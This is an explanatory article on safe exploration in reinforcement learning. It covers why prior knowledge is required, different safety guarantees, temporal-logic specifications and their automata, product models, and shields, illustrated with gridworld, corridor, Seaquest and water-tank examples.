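# Safe exploration with temporal logic and reachability, and the transition knowledge it requires

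## Why safe exploration needs prior knowledge

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, typically a program that controls a robot or plays a game, improves its behaviour by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. Over many steps, the agent adjusts its choices to collect more reward. To find out what works, it has to explore, which means taking actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict. Safe exploration is the problem of doing this without causing harm.

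Formal methods is the part of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically. To make exploration safe, researchers in this field write down a rule for what must not happen, compute which actions could lead to a violation, and block those actions while the agent learns. The proof that the agent will follow the rule is only as reliable as the information about the environment it uses, and some of that information has to come from outside the learning process.

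### The learning loop and its transition model

In a simple example, a robot on a grid of floor cells has to reach a charging station at the far end. One cell is a pit, and the cell just north of it is wet. Whenever the robot drives out of the wet cell, in any direction, it slides into the pit with probability 0.05 and otherwise goes where it steered. The short route to the charger crosses the wet cell, and a longer route goes around it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes a similar problem in which a robot has to cross an island without touching the water.

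The standard mathematical description of such a situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states (here the cells), actions (north, east, south, west), a transition model and a reward function. The transition model $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. For the wet cell and the action "east", it assigns 0.05 to the pit and 0.95 to the cell to the east. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the discounted sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$ of the rewards $r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

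Someone who has the whole MDP can compute the best policy without moving the robot. In reinforcement learning, the agent usually starts without the transition model, so it has to act in order to learn. Two common exploration methods are epsilon-greedy, which picks a random action some fraction of the time (this epsilon is unrelated to the risk limit ε below), and R-max, which treats untried actions as if they were excellent. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that neither method includes any attempt to avoid dangerous situations, and that a more sophisticated explorer could do worse, since consistently following a bad plan can do more harm than acting at random.

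A large negative reward for falling into the pit can teach an agent to avoid it, but only after the agent has fallen in. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which a delivery drone received a penalty for each safety violation and eventually learned to avoid collisions by colliding. Simulated collisions use some computing time, but the owner of a single physical drone would lose it before it learned anything from the penalty.

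### Two environments that agree until it is too late

Suppose the robot is in a cell $s$ from which it has never driven north, and two MDPs, $M_1$ and $M_2$, differ only in what happens when it does. Driving north opens a shortcut to the charger in $M_1$ but drops the robot into the pit in $M_2$.

Until the robot drives north from $s$, any history of observations is equally probable in $M_1$ and $M_2$. So any learning algorithm has the same probability $p$ of ever trying "north" in $s$ in both environments. In $M_2$ the robot therefore falls into the pit with probability at least $p$. If the designer insists on no falls, $p$ has to be zero, and then the robot never finds the shortcut in $M_1$. More experience of the other cells does not help, because it gives no information about the one transition where the two environments differ.

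Forbidding the robot from doing anything untried would rule out the shortcut, and it also fails at the first step, when every action is untried. Suppose there are four possible environments, and a different one of the four directions is fatal in each. The robot's probabilities for its first move add up to 1, so it must choose at least one direction with probability 1/4 or more. In the environment where that direction is fatal, its first move kills it with at least that probability. Standing still avoids this only if the robot can stand still and somebody knows that doing so is harmless, which is itself prior knowledge. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, state that without any prior knowledge, no guarantee is possible even for the first step. Their algorithm therefore starts from a set of states and actions that the designer has identified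 as safe.

The argument that safe exploration needs prior knowledge is fairly old. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* describes an agent whose first output sends it to either "heaven", where every later reward is 1, or "hell", where every later reward is 0. Two environments can differ only in which output leads where, and no single system does well in both. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states the problem in terms of regret, the shortfall against the best possible policy. Any algorithm's regret grows in proportion to time in at least one of two such environments, so the agent never makes up for its first mistake.

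Formal-methods researchers start from the premise that safe exploration needs prior knowledge. In its related work section, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) calls an exploration process safe if it never visits an undesirable state, and says that only external knowledge can achieve this. It cites *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015), which defines external knowledge as knowledge that does not come from the agent's interaction with the system. The shielding paper's reason is that a random explorer has to visit a bad state before it can label the state as bad.

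A robot can still learn about danger from harmless evidence. If the floor slopes down towards the pit, the robot can measure the slope and turn back. But it cannot safely learn that slopes go with pits, so someone has to supply that knowledge. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) supplies knowledge of this kind by assuming that similar states are similarly safe. It calls the task impossible without prior knowledge, for instance when safety can change abruptly from one state to the next.

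Much of learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, call an environment recoverable if, after any finite sequence of actions, the agent can still reach the best long-run average reward (in a slightly weakened sense of "average"). Their learner for a closely related class of environments repeatedly picks a candidate environment where it could earn more reward than under its current hypothesis, and acts as though that candidate were the true one until the evidence contradicts it. On the grid, this means driving north from $s$ because some candidate has a shortcut there. The other common approach is to reset the agent after each failure. Neither assumption prevents safety violations. If a crane lifts the robot out of the pit after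 every fall, the environment is recoverable, but each fall is still a violation.

Without any prior knowledge, an agent can still aim to avoid repeating a catastrophic mistake, which is the more modest goal of *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022). Even this requires a signal that identifies which of the agent's actions was the mistake, and that action may have come many steps before the damage.

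### A specification, a transition model, and a computation

Because of that delay, knowing where the pit is is not enough to avoid it. Roderick and colleagues give the example of a tightrope walker who has lost balance and not yet fallen, but can no longer do anything to prevent the fall. Their agent knows in advance which actions are immediately dangerous and has to learn how actions change the state. Turchetta and colleagues instead give their rover a known, deterministic transition model, and it has to learn which places are unsafe. In both cases the agent has one of these two kinds of knowledge and learns the other, starting from a region that the designer knows to be safe.

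A formal safety argument makes both halves explicit and adds a third ingredient:

- a specification, which is a precise statement of the behaviour that the designer allows, such as "the robot never enters the pit". It can also concern the order and timing of events; Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a valve that, once open, has to stay open for at least three seconds.
- a transition model, or some cruder stand-in for one.
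- a computation that works out, from the first two, which states and actions can lead to a violation.

On the grid, the computation works backwards from the pit. Every action in the wet cell may end in the pit, so a robot that may take no risk must also avoid the wet cell. The cells around it are safe because each has an action that leads somewhere dry, but the robot must not take the action that drives onto the wet cell. A shield, the component that blocks such actions while the agent learns, needs only this list of unsafe cells and actions.

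An error in any of the three ingredients invalidates the conclusion, and the proof does not reveal the error. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that if the model wrongly marks a state as unproblematic, the shield will not protect against reaching it. Similarly, a shield that keeps a drone out of every state labelled "collision" cannot ensure that the vision system recognises an obstacle. In the previous section's terms, the transition model distinguishes $M_1$ from $M_2$. If the designer believes the robot is in $M_1$ but it is in $M_2$, the computation will still succeed and approve the drive north.

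### Four guarantees that sound alike

Papers on safe reinforcement learning promise rather different things under the word "safe", and the differences decide how much prior knowledge they need.

The strictest guarantee is that no violation ever occurs. For the robot, this rules out the wet cell whether the probability of slipping is 0.05 or 0.0001, because the guarantee depends only on the transition graph, which shows which next states are possible. Much of the literature states the guarantee as a constraint that holds "almost surely", meaning with probability 1, and *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats several problems in which such constraints apply even during training. However, one formulation in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) requires only that the accumulated cost stay below a threshold with probability 1, so if the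 threshold is above zero, the agent may do some damage in every run.

A weaker guarantee bounds the probability of a violation by a risk limit ε. In *RECREG*, for example, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) look for the policy with the most reward among those that satisfy the specification with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. With ε = 0.05 the robot may cross the wet cell once, but crossing twice raises the probability of a fall to $1 - 0.95^2 \approx 0.098$, which exceeds the limit. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on the period ε covers. A risk of one in a thousand at every step gives a 99% chance of at least one violation over 5,000 independent steps. Roderick and colleagues warn against confusing the risk per step with the risk over the whole run, and they bound the risk for the entire run, however long it is. Goodall and Belardinelli divide ε into a budget for each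 step, with the budgets adding up to no more than ε.

Confidence is also a probability, but it differs from risk. Suppose nobody knows the slip probability, but an engineer has watched a hundred crossings without a slip. If the slip probability were 0.03 or more, a hundred clean crossings would happen less than 5% of the time. The engineer can therefore state with confidence 0.95 that the slip probability is below 0.03. Here 0.03 bounds the risk, which is a property of the floor, while 0.95 is $1 - \alpha$ with α = 0.05, the rate at which the inference method produces correct statements. Asking for confidence 0.99 from the same hundred crossings raises the bound on the risk to about 0.045, although the floor has not changed. In the grid as described, the true slip probability is 0.05, so an engineer who happens to see a hundred clean crossings (about a 0.6% chance) will make a false statement,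 and a robot that relies on it will run a larger risk than it has computed. Obtaining the bound also requires someone to make the hundred crossings first.

The two kinds of probability can also appear together, or one can look like the other. Roderick and colleagues guarantee that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the agent never takes a dangerous action. As long as the agent's estimates are right, its safe set leaves no route to a dangerous action, so $\delta$, like $\alpha$, bounds the probability that the estimates are wrong.

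Finally, a constraint can limit expected cost. This is the usual approach in constrained MDPs, which assign a cost to undesirable events and cap its average over runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example of how widely damage can vary between episodes under such a limit. The agent may go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or go right and stop. If the damage may never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right in every episode. If only the expected damage has to stay within a limit $c$, the best policy goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$ each time. For $c = 5$ that probability is 5/6, so one episode in six involves no damage, while about 13% involve more than twice the limit.

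An expected-cost limit can still bound the probability of a violation. If each violation costs 1, the probability of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number of violations, so capping the expected number at 0.05 also caps the probability at 0.05. A cap of 1 or more places no limit on the probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds this bound into the cost function. Over the $T+1$ states of a run, each unsafe state costs $1 - \frac{\delta}{T+1}$ and each safe state costs $-\frac{\delta}{T+1}$. The total is the number of unsafe states minus $\delta$, so requiring its expectation to be at most zero keeps the probability of any unsafe state at or below $\delta$. (With discounting, this holds only up to an error that vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1.) A cap on the probability does not imply the same cap on the expected number. For example,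 a robot that falls into the pit in 4% of runs and stays there for ten steps each time averages 0.4 unsafe states per run, so it satisfies a risk limit of 0.05 but violates an expected-cost limit of 0.05.

### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

None of the four guarantees specifies when it starts to apply. García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as respecting safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes", so a method can qualify even if it is safe only after training. According to Roderick and colleagues, methods based on constrained MDPs can learn the dynamics and the safety information as they go, but guarantee safety only for the final policy. That is enough for an agent that trains in an accurate simulator, but not for a robot that learns on the factory floor, where training itself is dangerous.

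In *RECREG*, when the safety guarantee takes effect depends on what the designer knows. In the first mode, the designer knows the exact transition probabilities, and the guarantee holds from the first training step. In the second, the algorithm estimates the probabilities from its own experience, so the guarantee is statistical and holds only after enough data has been collected. In the third, the algorithm estimates the risk of each action directly, without building a model, and the theory guarantees only eventual convergence. The two-environments argument implies that the second and third modes can hardly offer stronger guarantees, because the early data must come from actions that nobody has yet shown to be safe.

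### What kinds of knowledge researchers assume

Prior knowledge helps by ruling out $M_2$ as a possible environment, or at least by bounding the probability of the pit. The strongest assumption is that the exact transition probabilities are known, but the transition graph is enough to guarantee no violation. A conservative abstraction requires even less detail. It is a simplified model that keeps only what matters for safety and allows everything the real system can do, so whatever is safe in the abstraction is safe in reality. For cars and aircraft, the knowledge usually consists of equations of motion and a disturbance bound, which limits how far the real dynamics can deviate from the equations. Smoothness assumptions, like those of Turchetta and colleagues, let the agent infer the safety of an unvisited place from measurements nearby. A backup policy, which the designer already knows to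 be safe, takes over when the agent proposes a doubtful action, and it need not describe the rest of the environment. Recorded data, such as demonstrations by a human pilot, provide transitions that the agent does not have to risk trying itself, though García and Fernández note that the agent loses this guidance once it reaches a state that no demonstration covers.

The agent can also get the outside information while it is learning. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) assumes no prior knowledge of the environment and instead gives the agent a mentor to consult. The robot at the edge of $s$ then needs no prior information about whether north is a shortcut or a pit, as long as it asks before driving and the mentor knows the answer.

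## From a temporal logic rule to states that must not be reached

"The robot never enters the pit" is a rule about single states, so a program can check it by comparing each new cell with a list of forbidden ones. A rule about order or timing is harder to check because whether a move breaks it can depend on what happened earlier in the run. For both kinds of rule, formal-methods researchers write the rule as a formula, translate the formula into a small automaton that tracks the run, and combine the automaton with the model of the environment. Breaking either kind of rule then means entering one of a fixed set of states in the combined model.

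### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for rules about sequences of events. Its basic elements are atomic propositions, such as "pit", "wet" or "charger", which are either true or false at each step. The labelling function $L$ maps each state to the set of propositions true in it. A run through the states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$ therefore produces a sequence of labels $L(s_0), L(s_1), L(s_2), \ldots$, called a trace. An LTL formula is true or false of a trace.

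*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds every formula from single propositions and the constant $\top$, which is always true. If $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are formulas, then so are $\neg\varphi$ ("not"), $\varphi \wedge \psi$ ("and"), $\mathbf{X}\varphi$ ("next") and $\varphi \,\mathbf{U}\, \psi$ ("until"). "Or", "if … then" ($\rightarrow$), "eventually" ($\mathbf{F}\varphi = \top \,\mathbf{U}\, \varphi$) and "always" ($\mathbf{G}\varphi = \neg \mathbf{F} \neg \varphi$) are abbreviations.

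| Formula | Holds at step $i$ if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{X}\varphi$ (next) | $\varphi$ holds at step $i+1$ | $\mathbf{X}\,\text{charger}$: the robot is at the charger one step from now |
| $\varphi \,\mathbf{U}\, \psi$ (until) | $\psi$ holds at some step $j \ge i$, and $\varphi$ holds at every step from $i$ to $j-1$ | $\neg\text{wet} \,\mathbf{U}\, \text{charger}$: the robot reaches the charger and keeps off the wet cell until then |
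| $\mathbf{F}\varphi$ (eventually) | $\varphi$ holds at some step $j \ge i$ | $\mathbf{F}\,\text{charger}$: the robot recharges at some point |
| $\mathbf{G}\varphi$ (always) | $\varphi$ holds at every step $j \ge i$ | $\mathbf{G}\neg\text{pit}$: the robot never enters the pit |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. Operators can be nested. For example, $\mathbf{G}(\text{wet} \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\neg\text{wet})$ means the robot never spends two steps in a row on the wet cell, and $\mathbf{G}\mathbf{F}\,\text{charger}$ means it visits the charger infinitely often. LTL formulas are about infinite traces. To apply such rules to a program that stops, Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat its last state as repeating forever.

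### Safety, liveness and bad prefixes

Suppose the rule is $\mathbf{F}\,\text{charger}$ and the robot has driven for a million steps without recharging. It has not broken the rule, because it could still recharge at the next step. With $\mathbf{G}\neg\text{pit}$, on the other hand, a single fall settles the matter. A finite trace is a bad prefix of a rule if every infinite continuation of it violates the rule. Alpern and Schneider use this idea to separate two classes of rules:

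- A rule is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix.
- A rule is a liveness property if every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies it.

A liveness property such as "eventually recharge" has no bad prefixes, so no finite run can violate it. This is a problem for a shield, which has to decide at a particular step whether to block an action, because the rule sets no deadline for recharging.

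A time limit solves this. A trace violates the rule "recharge within 100 steps", written $\mathbf{F}^{\le 100}\,\text{charger}$, as soon as steps 0 to 100 pass without a recharge. The notation abbreviates a long formula that uses only "or" and "next". The timed rule is stricter, because a robot that first recharges at step 101 satisfies $\mathbf{F}\,\text{charger}$ but violates the timed version. The designer therefore has to choose a limit that the robot can meet.

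Some rules belong to neither class. The rule $\neg\text{wet} \,\mathbf{U}\, \text{charger}$ combines a safety property (the robot does not enter the wet cell before it has reached the charger) with a liveness property (it eventually reaches the charger). Alpern and Schneider prove that every rule can be split this way. Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shield only from the safety part of the specification. A shield for the safety part of the "until" rule would let the robot stand still forever, so something else, usually the reward, has to get it to the charger.

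It is often easy to see that a formula expresses a safety property. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) cites a sufficient condition: the formula's only temporal operators are "always" and "next", and "not" appears only directly before propositions.

Whether a prefix is bad depends only on the formula, not on the environment. If the pit has no exit, a robot at the bottom will never recharge, but its trace is not a bad prefix of $\mathbf{F}\,\text{charger}$, because some continuation of the labels would satisfy the formula. Similarly, a robot that is sliding towards the pit and cannot stop has not yet produced a bad prefix of $\mathbf{G}\neg\text{pit}$. Determining that the fall is inevitable requires a transition model.

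### From a formula to an automaton

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite set of states, one of which is the start state. It reads a trace one label at a time, and for each state and label it has exactly one next state. Some of its states are accepting, and the DFA accepts a finite trace if it is in one of them after reading the last label. Every safety formula has a DFA that accepts exactly its bad prefixes, so reaching an accepting state means that the trace has violated the formula.

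One way to construct this automaton is to keep track of what the rest of the trace still has to satisfy:

1. The start state stands for the whole formula.
2. For each possible label, work out what remains to be satisfied after reading it. A proposition becomes true or false. $\mathbf{X}\varphi$ leaves $\varphi$. $\mathbf{G}\varphi$ leaves itself, together with whatever $\varphi$ leaves. $\varphi \,\mathbf{U}\, \psi$ leaves a choice: either what $\psi$ leaves, or what $\varphi$ leaves together with the "until" formula itself.
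3. Treat logically equivalent remainders as one, make each distinct remainder a state, and repeat step 2 until no new ones appear.
4. If no trace can satisfy a remainder, make it the accepting state. Every continuation of a bad prefix is also bad, so the automaton never leaves this state.

The procedure terminates because every remainder is a logical combination of parts of the original formula, and there are finitely many such combinations up to equivalence, though the number can be very large. Kupferman and Vardi, who use a different construction, find that the automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

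Step 4 also requires finding hidden contradictions. Kupferman and Vardi give the example $\mathbf{G}(p \vee (\mathbf{X}q \wedge \mathbf{X}\neg q))$. The rule is broken as soon as $p$ is false, because the alternative requires $q$ to be both true and false at the next step. An automaton that misses the contradiction will report the violation one step late. This can be too late for a shield meant to prevent the violation if the agent's next action is the harmful one.

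### A bomb in a corridor

One of the rules in Alshiekh and colleagues' grid-world experiments is that the robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. If $b$ means "the robot is on a bomb", the rule forbids three labels in a row that contain $b$:

$$\psi = \mathbf{G}\neg(b \wedge \mathbf{X}b \wedge \mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}b)$$

The construction above gives four states:

- $q_0$: the robot is not on a bomb. What remains is $\psi$.
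- $q_1$: it has been on a bomb for one step. What remains is $\psi \wedge \neg(b \wedge \mathbf{X}b)$, so the next two labels must not both contain $b$.
- $q_2$: it has been on a bomb for two steps. What remains is $\psi \wedge \neg b$, so the next label must not contain $b$.
- $q_3$: it has been on a bomb for three steps. No continuation can satisfy the rule, so this is the accepting state.

Each label with $b$ moves the automaton one state further, and each label without $b$ returns it to $q_0$. Once the automaton reaches $q_3$, it stays there. Before then, it acts as a counter that resets whenever the robot leaves the bomb.

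Now put the robot in a corridor of three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right, with a bomb in cell 2. It can go left, go right or stay, and for the moment every action works as intended. When the robot is in cell 2, the cell number does not show whether it may stay, because that depends on how long it has been there. The product model adds this information. Its states are pairs $(s, q)$ of a cell and an automaton state, and its transition model is

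$$P^{\otimes}\big((s',q') \mid (s,q), a\big) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } q' = \Delta(q, L(s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\Delta$ is the automaton's transition function. The robot moves according to the original transition model, and then the automaton reads the label of the new cell. It also reads the label of the starting cell before the first move, so a robot that starts on the bomb starts in $(2, q_1)$. A product state is a violating state if its automaton part is accepting.

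Three cells and four automaton states make twelve pairs, but a robot that starts in cell 1 can reach only seven of them. Before any violation it can be in $(1,q_0)$, $(2,q_1)$, $(2,q_2)$ or $(3,q_0)$. The other three are the violating states $(1,q_3)$, $(2,q_3)$ and $(3,q_3)$. The following two runs both start in cell 1:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe run | $(1,q_0)$ | $(2,q_1)$ | $(2,q_2)$ | $(3,q_0)$ | $(3,q_0)$ |
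| Violating run | $(1,q_0)$ | $(2,q_1)$ | $(2,q_2)$ | $(2,q_3)$ | $(3,q_3)$ |

In the second run, the robot leaves the bomb at step 4, but the product state is still violating because nothing can undo the breach. The runs are identical up to step 2, when the robot goes right in one and stays in the other. A shield for this corridor therefore has to block only "stay" in $(2,q_2)$. The same action is harmless in $(2,q_1)$, even though the robot is in the same cell.

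### Why satisfying the rule means avoiding states

For any policy $\pi$ and starting state $s$, with $s^{\otimes}$ the corresponding starting state of the product model, the probability of satisfying a safety formula $\varphi$ is

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(s \models \varphi) = 1 - \mathbb{P}_\pi(s^{\otimes} \models \mathbf{F}\,\text{violating})$$

The last term is the reachability probability, the chance of ever entering a violating product state. Goodall and Belardinelli prove the identity as a variant of a textbook theorem. The automaton is deterministic, so each run of the environment corresponds to exactly one run of the product model. The two runs are equally probable because the product model copies the environment's transition probabilities. A run violates $\varphi$ exactly when it has a bad prefix, which is exactly when the automaton reaches an accepting state. The violating runs therefore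 have the same total probability as the product runs that reach a violating state.

The last step works only for safety properties. The rule $\mathbf{F}\,\text{charger}$ has no bad prefixes, so its automaton would have no accepting states, and the formula above would give a probability of 1 of satisfying it even for a robot that never recharges.

To illustrate the identity, suppose the corridor is slippery, so that "left" and "right" each fail with probability 0.1 and leave the robot where it is. The robot crosses from cell 1 to cell 3 and then stays there. Once on the bomb, it violates the rule only if its next two attempts to leave both fail, which has probability $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$, so it satisfies the rule with probability 0.99. If it deliberately stays on the bomb for one step, it has only one attempt left, and the probability of a violation rises to 0.1.

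Slipping also changes what a shield has to block. If no violation may ever occur, the robot must not enter cell 2, because from $(2,q_1)$ two failures in a row are possible whatever it does. So the shield has to block "right" in cell 1, which was safe when every action worked. This difference comes entirely from the transition model, because the rule and its automaton are the same in both corridors.

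The identity reduces any formula to the problem of avoiding a set of states. If the transition model is known, the reachability probability can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the product model. A policy needs no record of the past beyond the current product state.

### How memory grows

The price of this generality is the size of the product model. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a submarine collects divers and has to surface for oxygen. Goodall and Belardinelli test the rule that the submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver:

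$$\mathbf{G}(\text{diver} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}^{\le 30}\,\text{surface})$$

The automaton needs 31 states besides the violating state. One is for when no deadline is running, and the other 30 count the steps since the pick-up. (The paper's main text gives 31 states and its appendix 32.) One counter is enough even if the submarine picks up several divers, because the first deadline is the earliest and surfacing meets all of them. Doubling the time limit would roughly double the number of states.

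Time limits make this automaton large. Another of their *Seaquest* specifications combines three requirements (surface only with a diver on board, never run out of oxygen, and never be hit), but its automaton has only five states. In one of their grid worlds, a robot that reaches a bomb has ten steps to get to a cell of another type and stay there for two steps. The automaton for this rule has 22 states, so the grid's 225 cells become 4,950 product states.

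However, the extra states add nothing new to learn about the environment. The designer knows $\Delta$ exactly, so after observing one move from $s$ to $s'$, the designer can work out what the same move would have done from every automaton state. Goodall and Belardinelli use this to update their learner for all automaton states after each real step. When they turned off these extra updates in one experiment with the 225-cell grid, the version of their method that does not learn a transition model converged more slowly and reached only a low probability of satisfying the rule.

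### Other specification languages

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) puts probability thresholds inside the formula. The formula $\mathbb{P}_{\ge 0.95}[\mathbf{G}\neg\text{pit}]$ holds in a state if the robot, starting there and following its policy, avoids the pit forever with probability at least 0.95. Thresholds can be nested. For example, $\mathbb{P}_{\ge 1}[\mathbf{G}\,\mathbb{P}_{\ge 0.99}[\mathbf{F}^{\le 100}\,\text{charger}]]$ requires that, wherever the robot goes, it has at least a 99% chance of reaching the charger within 100 steps. PCTL requires a threshold between nested temporal operators, which rules out the bomb formula as written above. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead apply a single threshold to a whole LTL safety formula. By the identity, $\mathbb{P}_{\ge 1-\varepsilon}(\varphi)$ means that the probability of reaching a violating state is at most $\varepsilon$.

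Signal temporal logic (STL) is for quantities that vary continuously, such as position, speed or battery charge. Instead of propositions it uses inequalities over measured values, and its operators have time windows. With $x$ for the robot's position and $c$ for the charger's, both in metres, the formula

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,500]}\,\mathbf{F}_{[0,100]}\,\big(\lVert x - c \rVert \le 1\big)$$

means that at every moment of the first 500 seconds, the robot will come within one metre of the charger during the following 100 seconds. After 600 seconds, it is always clear whether the robot has complied. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, use STL with finite windows for tasks such as periodic recharging, including at a charging station that moves. They enforce the formula throughout training, while several earlier methods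 only reward the agent for satisfying it.

GR(1) (generalized reactivity of rank 1) is a fragment of LTL for specifications in two parts: assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the system must provide as long as the assumptions hold. To find a controller, a program solves a game in which the environment may choose any inputs that the assumptions allow, and the system must choose outputs that meet the guarantees. Both parts can state that something happens again and again, so GR(1) covers some liveness rules. For example, a specification might require a robot to keep returning to the charger, assuming that the door to the charging room keeps opening.

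In this format, the specification includes some of the knowledge about the environment. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the assumptions as prior knowledge on which the shield relies. In its example of a pump where methane can be present, one assumption is that the water level gradually falls while the pump is running, and another is that high water and methane never occur together. Suppose the guarantees require pumping when the water is high and forbid it when methane is present. If high water and methane do occur together, no controller can satisfy both guarantees, and a proof that a controller is correct under the assumptions does not cover that case.

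### The labels and the formula can be wrong

The labelling function is prior knowledge too. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate the unknown transition probabilities from samples, but they take the labelling function as given, and so do Goodall and Belardinelli. A shield must check whether a move leads onto a bomb before the robot makes it, so it needs the labels of cells the robot has not yet visited. A robot that learned a cell's label only by entering it would face the same problem as the robot that could not distinguish a shortcut from a pit.

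Sensor labels can be wrong, and when a rule involves memory, one error can have a lasting effect. Suppose the robot stands on the bomb for five steps and its bomb detector fails at the third step. The automaton goes from $q_1$ to $q_2$, back to $q_0$, and then to $q_1$ and $q_2$ again. It never reaches the violating state, although the robot has stayed on the bomb for more than twice as long as the rule allows.

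The choice of propositions also affects which paths violate $\psi$. If two adjacent bombs share the label $b$, a robot that spends two steps on one and then one step on the other violates $\psi$, although it has not stayed on either for more than two steps. A designer who wants to allow this needs a separate proposition for each bomb.

Even with correct labels, a proof covers only the formula, which may not express what its author meant. One rule in Goodall and Belardinelli's appendix requires an agent that reaches a bomb to remain there for one more step. The appendix writes this as $(\neg B \wedge \mathbf{X}B) \rightarrow \mathbf{X}B$, which is true of every run because the conclusion repeats part of the condition. The description in words corresponds to $\mathbf{G}\big((\neg B \wedge \mathbf{X}B) \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}B\big)$. This formula needs a four-state automaton, and the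 appendix reports four states, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula. If a program had built the automaton from the printed formula, there would have been no violating states. The shield would then have allowed every action, and its proof that the agent satisfied the formula would still have been valid.

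## Shields built from a model of what can happen

The actions a shield has to block are easy to see in the three-cell corridor. In a larger product model, a program has to find them by looking more than one step ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car that has to slow down long before it reaches a cliff. Their method treats the environment as the agent's opponent in a game and finds the states in which it is already too late to guarantee safety. The designer needs a model of everything the environment might do next to set up this game. The model can be coarse, and it contains no probabilities.

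### Forerunners

The first shields, described in *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015), were designed to enforce a few critical rules on hardware circuits that are too complex to verify. One example is a traffic light controller for a crossing between a highway and a farm road. The two roads must never have a green light at the same time, both lights must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green may pass from one road to the other only after both have been red. The shield is a small extra circuit that reads the controller's output and immediately corrects any output that would break a rule. *Shield Synthesis* requires correctness, meaning the controller and the shield together always follow the rules, and minimum interference, meaning the shield changes the output only when necessary and as little as possible.

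This shield needs no model of the traffic because its rules are about the lights, which it sets itself. A rule about a robot's position or a tank's water level is harder to enforce, because the shield controls only the action and the environment determines what the action does.

*Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, 2015) assumes that the designer knows which moves a robot and its surroundings can make, but not the reward. A program first computes a permissive strategy, which allows several actions in a state. The robot satisfies the temporal logic specification whichever allowed actions it chooses. It then learns which of them earn the most reward.

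Wen and colleagues also show that under a liveness rule, there may be no best strategy with finite memory. In one of their examples, the system must eventually leave a state but earns a reward for every step it stays. Leaving later always earns more than leaving now, but staying forever breaks the rule. Safety rules avoid this problem because a finite table can list every safe action.

If a safety requirement limits the risk of a violation, an agent can exceed that limit by mixing choices from policies that each meet it. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (2015) gives an example. The rest of this section covers requirements that allow no violations, under which an agent can mix safe actions freely.

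### A water tank and its abstraction

Alshiekh and colleagues use a hot water tank that holds up to 100 litres as their running example. Each second, an agent decides whether the inflow valve is open or closed. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in a way nobody knows in advance, and the agent has to learn how to keep energy use low. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds to limit wear.

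The designer knows that between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second. The inflow is between 1 and 2 litres per second when the valve is open and zero when it is closed. The level therefore changes by 0 to +2 litres per second when the valve is open and by −1 to 0 when it is closed.

The abstraction rounds the level down to whole litres, which gives 100 states, from 0 to 99. From level $\ell$, an open valve can lead to $\ell$, $\ell+1$ or $\ell+2$, and a closed valve to $\ell-1$ or $\ell$. Rounding does not lose any possible changes in level. For example, if the level rises by 1.5 litres from 93.7 to 95.2, the rounded level goes from 93 to 95, which the abstraction allows. The abstraction leaves out energy use, temperature and how often people draw water.

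In the formal definition, a function $f$ maps each state of the MDP to an observation, here the rounded level. An abstraction is an automaton that reads pairs of actions and observations. It is conservative because it must accept every sequence that the MDP can produce. It may also accept sequences that never occur, such as an hour in which the inflow is always at its maximum while the valve is open. The MDP can have infinitely many states, as a tank with a continuous level does, and the designer may know it only approximately. The computation needed for a shield depends on the size of the abstraction and the specification, so details irrelevant to the rule don't add to it.

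### The safety game

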